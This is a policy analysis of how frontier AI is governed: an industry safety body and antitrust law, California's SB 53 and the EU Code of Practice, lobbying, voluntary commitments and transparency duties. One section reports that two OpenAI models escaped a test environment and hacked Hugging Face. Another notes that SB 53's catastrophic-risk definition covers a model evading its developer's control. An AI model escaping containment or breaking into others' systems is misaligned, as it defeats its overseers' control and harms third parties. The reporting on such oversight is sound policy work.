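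FINRA is also a poor model for the testing that Hassabis proposed. It mainly checks how firms treat customers and run their business, and it doesn't test products in a laboratory to see whether they are dangerous. Amodei's comparison with aviation fits that task better, since the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before airlines can use it. FINRA is more useful as an example of how to fund a regulator and make its members obey.

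### Five design questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the FINRA model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* in July 2026, when federal supervision still looked likely. They raised five questions the body's designers would have to settle. Removing the government from the plan makes several of them harder to settle.

They list independence first. They compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA reserves a majority of its board for public members, but those members' interests can also shift over time. SAFA would need a rule on questions such as whether someone who owns Anthropic shares can count as independent.

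A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and its findings might themselves be dangerous. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a new pathogen, the testers would need a secure way to tell the government. But if SAFA treated everything as secret, it might turn into an arm of the intelligence services.

Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body that American companies pay for. The American public may not trust a body that tests only for the dangers that companies and security agencies worry about and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. SAFA's planned functions, as reported, all concern safety and security.

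The fourth question is about access and talent. Developers currently decide which outsiders can test a model, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An independent board is of limited use if its staff can see only what a company chooses to show them. Many of the people who know how to run these tests also work for the developers.

Researchers have no settled method for deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous, and models quickly reach the top scores on many benchmarks. A certificate can also go out of date when a developer updates the model or connects it to new tools. These are problems for Hassabis's plan, which uses benchmarks to decide which models to review and whether they pass.

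Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating three jobs: defining what counts as safe, building shared testing infrastructure and evaluating the models. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions. AI companies could still fund the infrastructure, for example through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

The split is practical because writing a specification takes a small group of experts and costs far less than running large models thousands of times, which takes a lot of computing power. A government or foundation could plausibly pay for the specification alone. Even with neutral funding, companies would keep some influence, because specification writers would still need information from the developers, and JTC 21's experience suggests that companies with plenty of staff time have an advantage in drafting. But the proposal would at least stop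 a developer from threatening to withdraw its money over an inconvenient definition.

### What antitrust law allows

SAFA's founders compete for the same customers, so US antitrust law limits what they can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies normally decide for themselves how much to produce, what to charge and how quickly to improve their products. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would miss out on better models that one company might have released to win business from the others.

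A "naked" agreement is one that limits competition without being part of any useful joint project. Courts usually condemn naked agreements on price or output without examining their effects in detail. Agreements to hold back innovation are also suspect. In the 1960s the Justice Department accused US carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement that prohibited such an agreement. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues that competitors can't be trusted to choose the best pace of innovation because they will choose the most profitable one. He allows that a serious enough threat might lead a court to decide differently.

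Courts judge genuine standard setting more leniently, under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the standards body has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. The body can then defend the standard by showing that it benefits competition, for instance by giving buyers reliable information. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive standard would provide the same benefits.

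A body that covers a whole industry will usually have market power, so antitrust disputes mostly concern the standard and how the members adopted it. In *Eliason*, a refrigerator manufacturer challenged a private standards body that had refused to approve its design. The court upheld the refusal, saying that a challenger must show either that the body discriminated against it or that the conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

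Safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to stop its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that a restriction improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. This is a serious obstacle for AI companies that want to slow down because they believe competition is making them careless.

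### Allied Tube and Hydrolevel

Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can misuse a respectable standards body. *Allied Tube* (1988) concerned the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many state and local governments adopted as law. A manufacturer wanted the code to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Companies that made steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel companies, could be liable even though the recruits had followed the association's formal rules.

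*Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a much smaller group. Hydrolevel had developed a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the leading competitor was vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the relevant safety code. He and the committee's chairman helped prepare a question to the society about such devices. The chairman then drafted the society's answer, which suggested that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe, and the competitor used it to discourage customers. The Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority.

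Both cases depended on how the decision was made, not on whether safety standards are a good idea. In *Allied Tube* the steel companies packed the vote, and in *Hydrolevel* a competitor helped produce what looked like a neutral opinion. SAFA could reduce the second risk by keeping a developer's employees out of decisions about competing models. Packing is harder to prevent if the founders choose all the voting members.

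### Two possible SAFA rules

Suppose SAFA adopted a rule that every member must let an accredited auditor test a frontier model for 30 days before release and must publish the results. This would clearly be an agreement among competitors who together probably have market power, and it might delay some products by a few weeks. SAFA could argue in its defence that customers could compare models on the same tests, and that each company could still develop its models as quickly as it liked. A court would probably uphold the rule if the tests were relevant, the 30 days were necessary and any developer could use the auditors on equal terms.

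The details could change the result. If ten days were enough for the tests, a challenger could point to a shorter period as a less restrictive alternative. If SAFA charged every developer $5 million for an audit, the fee would barely affect a large company but might force a small one to give up its launch. And if OpenAI employees could vote to reject a model from Meta, the procedure would begin to resemble the one in *Hydrolevel*.

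Now suppose the members agreed that nobody would release a model much more capable than today's best until all three founders were ready. This rule would limit innovation directly, without testing whether any particular model was dangerous, and would give each founder a veto over its competitors' products. SAFA's best defence would be that the industry needed time to make its models safe, but that is close to the argument the Supreme Court rejected in the engineers' case. The agreement would probably be unlawful unless Congress allowed it.

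A rule against releasing a model that failed a test for biological weapons risks would be easier to defend. Hovenkamp notes that members of a standards body may agree not to use a product identified as unsafe. The restriction would depend on evidence about one model, and the developer could lift it by fixing the problem.

Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown would have a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge under federal supervision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. SAFA's founders would lose the chance of similar protection if they went ahead without the government.

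### The lawsuit and the search for an exemption

The companies have known about the antitrust risk from the start. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and said that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for a waiver. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports, and that it treats Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the risk.

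The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Several executives can say that a slowdown would be good without promising one another to slow down, and discussing common tests is a separate activity. Even so, the case gives SAFA's founders a reason not to discuss the pace of development at their meetings.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions at once. The two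 requests can be consistent, since a company could want the government to set safety rules and also want permission to cooperate until it does.

Supporters of an antitrust exemption say that legal uncertainty discourages useful work. Just Security published an argument that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't cooperate more on these risks, and that each company is under pressure to cut its testing short to avoid falling behind. One suggestion, published in Lawfare, is to copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

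Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, although many wanted guidance from the government. Companies can get this through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate about a waiver suggests.

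US law could help SAFA a little. Since 2004, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its work has been able to limit its liability to the actual damage instead of three times that amount. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. A body in which three developers made all the decisions would struggle to qualify, so SAFA's founders have a reason to share control.

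The main bill before Congress is much narrower than the exemption the companies want. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. The legislation would let companies share information and help one another counter threats such as the theft of American models or their use as weapons by adversaries. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

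The bill would give companies a defence in court if they could prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security (PolicyRisk, 2026). It would not prevent lawsuits, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the conduct.

The bill's protection for SAFA's ordinary work is less clear. In a statement published by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), Google's John Connell welcomed the bill as a way to collaborate on standards and benchmarks as well as threats. A common test for stolen or weaponised models might fit the bill's purpose, but a general agreement to slow development almost certainly would not.

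Congress does not seem to have acted on the bill since July. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker entry for the Senate version, lists no action other than its introduction, and wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) places it with the Judiciary Committee. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

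## How company practice and lobbying become rules

SAFA's founders hope to agree on standards among themselves, and governments might adopt those standards later. Safety frameworks have already gone from company practice to law. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires every large frontier developer to have one.

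### The safety framework's path into law

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also contributed to the idea. It had advised Anthropic and published its own outline in the same month. Anthropic borrowed its graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and it promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. OpenAI's December 2023 version rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk and allowed the release only of models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's May 2024 version was less strict because it let the company choose between pausing and adding further checks.

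A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model. The commitments carried no penalties. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published a framework or a draft of one in the first ten days of February 2025. Some other signatories missed the deadline.

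The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from those models' advanced abilities. The Act does not mention safety frameworks, but the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, does. A signatory with such a model commits to writing a framework, following it and giving it to the Commission's AI Office. California passed SB 53 two months later.

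| Element | First company frameworks | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own and justifies them | Each company sets its own |
| Stopping if safeguards fall short | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to | Yes, in the extreme case | The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable | No such duty |
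| Outside testing | Limited | Explain how outsiders take part | Required, with exceptions | Describe how the company uses it |
| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement | None | None | Fines for breaching the AI Act | Civil penalties of up to $1 million |

The thresholds remained at every stage, and the company could still choose them. Lawmakers mainly added incident-reporting duties and penalties for developers that ignore their own frameworks. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

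Of the companies' promises, the promise to stop carried over least into law. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law doesn't forbid it to deploy a dangerous one. For example, if a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 80% on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons, releasing one that scores 85% breaks the framework and therefore the law. But if the developer first raises the limit to 90% and publishes the change with its reasons within 30 days, it appears to comply.

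### Who had access to the Code's drafters

Thirteen independent experts led the writing of the Code of Practice, and the AI Office organised the process. More than 1,000 parties asked the AI Office to take part, and it approved nearly 400 organisations. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes how these organisations' opportunities to take part differed. The two groups interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers, and they published their account before the Code was final.

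The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Nearly half of the developers reported to be on the list were US companies, fifteen in all, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations went to crowded meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They sent in questions beforehand, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants said they never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

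Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, the organisers were telling them that only minor changes were possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants in the process "heavily outweighed" the model developers. It was right about the numbers. If 15 companies were nearly half of the developers' list, the list had a little over 30 names, or about 8% of the approved organisations. But one place in a small workshop with the drafters gives a company more influence than many places in a meeting where nobody can speak.

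There were good reasons to consult developers separately, since the Code sets out what they must do with technology that few others have worked on. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society. Neither point explains why the other participants never saw the minutes.

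The Commission did not reply to Corporate Europe Observatory before publication. When the Commission released the final Code, it described the text as the work of independent experts, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders. That description addresses the criticism that too few people took part, but not the complaint about unequal access.

The investigators also examined the consultants who helped run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and the think tank CEPS has Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Insiders said the consultants mostly handled logistics, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest,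 though they could be problematic. The investigators did not show that the consultants had distorted any comments.

### What changed between the drafts

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. Google and Microsoft argued in papers for EU governments that the draft went beyond the AI Act.

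The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" in the list of systemic risks that developers must always assess. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make it optional, and the third draft did so. A developer would now have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced abilities.

The copyright rules also became weaker. The second draft required developers to check whether datasets they obtained from others complied with copyright law. The third draft required them only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier measures would reverse the burden of proof.

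The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, and the timing is consistent with successful lobbying. But the companies also had a legal argument, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a much weaker model can discriminate too. The drafters made the choice the companies wanted, though the law also left room for the opposite one, since the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models.

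There was other pressure in the same direction. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The US government later wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome. The drafts do not show how much the companies' papers added to this pressure.

The final Code kept discrimination off the compulsory list, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The drafters deleted the measure on other people's datasets but strengthened the passage on models that reproduce copyrighted works. Signatories must now install "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards instead of only making reasonable efforts.

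Even so, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, a subject the AI Act itself covers relatively little. They also warn that the Act's reliance on self-regulation could weaken the limits on AI agents, because developers have so much discretion and industry helps set the standards.

### Who signed the Code

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made much the same objection to the second draft.

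The drafters of a voluntary code need signatures, which gives the largest companies leverage. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the model developers didn't sign it, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to sign. The concessions did not persuade Meta, but they may have helped persuade Google, which signed despite its earlier doubts. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

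### How California narrowed SB 53

California's legislature had first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 largely on their report.

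SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a bill with annual independent audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The committee's second analysis, dated 11 September, lists the changes legislators had since made "to address opposition concerns". They had removed the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and could instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

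Several smaller requirements also disappeared. In the July version, a developer had to say how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments, how much access outside testers had received and how it had limited what they could disclose. By September it only had to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore report that an outside group tested a model without saying whether the group had two days or two months.

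Not every change favoured developers. The September text explicitly requires a developer to comply with its own framework, whereas the July text required it to write, implement and publish one. The explicit requirement matters because, without the audits, the state has no regular independent check on whether developers follow their frameworks.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it. The committee doesn't say who asked for which change.

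### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says, more mildly, that OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom had signed it.

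In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned that small companies could not afford to comply with rules designed for large ones. It also suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of some of the state's requirements, if the rule meets certain conditions, but it has no such provision for the EU Code.

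On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI's proposed changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

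The proposed monitoring duty was narrow. It would cover conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits that description well. Read literally, the duty would not cover a model that escaped its test environment but did nothing to anyone else's systems.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Calvin also found OpenAI's description of its past support for the law "a little funny". The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, leaving little time to act on it.

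### Whether stricter rules protect the leaders

One explanation for OpenAI's change is that it wanted to raise its rivals' costs. A company can gain from an expensive rule if its competitors are less able to afford it. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed duties could create a "moat" around established developers if California eventually applied them to more companies.

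The argument is strongest for fixed costs, which are the same for every company. The table shows how a hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would affect four imaginary developers that have all trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply.

| Annual revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue | Full duties at July's $100 million threshold? | Full duties under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
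| $20 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| $600 million | 3.3% | Yes | Yes |
| $200 million | 10% | Yes | No |

Without a revenue threshold, the smallest developer's burden would be 100 times the largest developer's, relative to revenue. SB 53 removes most of this effect by exempting the smallest developer from having a safety framework. That developer must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short document with basic facts about each new model. Legislators raised the threshold in response to the bill's opponents, so lobbying against SB 53 made the bill less useful to a large company that wanted to hold back small ones.

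The threshold does not remove the effect completely. A developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million would face the full $20 million cost, or about 4% of its revenue. The threshold also does not protect large rivals. OpenAI had already begun paying for stronger controls after the Hugging Face incident, so a new law might cost it little extra, while a large competitor that had done less would have to catch up.

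Some costs grow with a company's size. OpenAI said its new safeguards needed a lot of computing power as well as engineering work. If monitoring adds 2% to the cost of training (again an invented figure), a developer that spends $5 billion on training pays $100 million, and one that spends $200 million pays $4 million. Both pay the same share, so this kind of cost gives the larger developer no advantage.

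Concern about risk could also explain the request. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, and OpenAI says it delayed its research to improve security. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI against its competitors.

A company that takes the risk seriously may still want a law, because acting alone puts it at a disadvantage. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading developers were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. A common rule would reduce the cautious developer's disadvantage, but it would also raise careless competitors' costs. A company could therefore request the same rule out of concern about the risk or to raise those costs.

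OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and asking for regulation could show officials and investors that it was responding to the hack. It also wants states to pass similar laws that could eventually become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", and has supported stronger versions of SB 53 in New York and Illinois. Compatible rules would be easier for it to follow than many different ones.

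It is unclear from the public evidence which motive mattered most. How OpenAI acts when a rule goes against its interests would be better evidence than its general statements. At the time of its request, it had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California did not change the law. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

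### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models. By July, officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing them, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

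On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives its four points:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
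- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The published accounts of the four points also don't mention any duty to make the auditor's findings public.

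A White House task force has since added deadlines. The companies should have their internal teams and external evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. A company may therefore hire an evaluator a month before it has to finish the controls the evaluator will examine. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing them are unknown. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord itself nonbinding.

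*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says the agreement is in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was more critical, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

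The external audits are the most significant part, because California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. If all six companies hire auditors on time, they will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical. Illinois has already gone further by passing a law that requires annual independent audits from 2028.

The Joint Commitment could also gain some legal force through SB 53. If external audits become an industry best practice and a developer promises them in its safety framework, California can enforce that promise. A developer could avoid this by leaving audits out of its framework and describing best practices only in general terms.

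### The Dumfries House Principles

A second set of promises, sponsored by Britain's King Charles III, followed on 4 December 2026. The king had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises international discussions, led confidential talks on the text during the autumn. The text contains ten principles, including human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and "prudence at the frontier".

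Most of this is too general to test, but the practical advice under the headings is more specific. For example, Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most important decisions about health, justice, education or security. The principles carry no penalties, and no organisation checks whether companies follow them.

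It isn't clear who has committed to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions people from these companies only as participants, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a safety framework. The Joint Commitment is closer to that model than the Dumfries House Principles are, because it sets dates and specifies people and committees that companies should have in place. Outsiders may still struggle to judge how well those people and committees work. The Dumfries text has no deadline and no document for each company to produce.

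Governments could still build on the principles unveiled by King Charles III and tech leaders. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit that November, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though the decisions were theirs alone.

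## What transparency reports must contain

California's SB 53 lists the documents a frontier developer must produce and when each is due. The developer must publish some of them and send the others only to the state. New York and Illinois have copied most of the law's text. The EU's Code of Practice covers similar subjects, but most of the detail goes only to the regulator. A company can endorse the Dumfries House Principles without publishing anything.

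### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the count includes both the original training run and later work on the model. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so the law applies even though neither stage would be enough alone.

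A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a very large company therefore has the full set of duties. An independent start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't have those duties until the following January.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is narrowly defined. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would probably exclude both a chatbot that encouraged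 many people to harm themselves in separate conversations and a model that discriminated against job applicants.

### The framework and the report on each model

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the review before a model is released or used extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) from theft, how it responds to incidents and who makes sure that staff follow the framework.

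The law does not say how much the developer must write about each subject, so a company that said only that it seldom used outside evaluators would have described its approach. New York's version is slightly more demanding because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

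The statute does not define "substantially modified". A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether a change is substantial, so a company that updates a model every few weeks has some freedom to choose which updates need a new report. The duty to publish a report also depends on deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for use. A model that only the company's own staff use does not need a public report, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as deployment.

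### Reports that go only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

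The phrase "any assessment" is a weakness. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and no rule specifies what the assessment must include, a company has a reason to do a less rigorous one or skip it. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the developer to cover internal use in its framework and to follow that framework, but the developer still designs the assessment.

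A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

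According to Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential portal. Members of the public can also report incidents there. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and combined information.

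### Changes, false statements and penalties

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need the state's approval, and the law sets no test for the justification.

The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This gives a company some protection if it honestly reports a test result that later turns out to be wrong.

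Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident does not face it.

A large developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, as critics have accused OpenAI of doing with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A detailed framework gives the state more to enforce, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer a vague one.

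### How the four sets of rules compare

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

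| | SB 53 (California) | Code of Practice (EU) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | AI Act duties since August 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
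| **For the public** | | | | |
| Framework | Yes, from large developers | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Yes, from large developers | Yes, from large developers |
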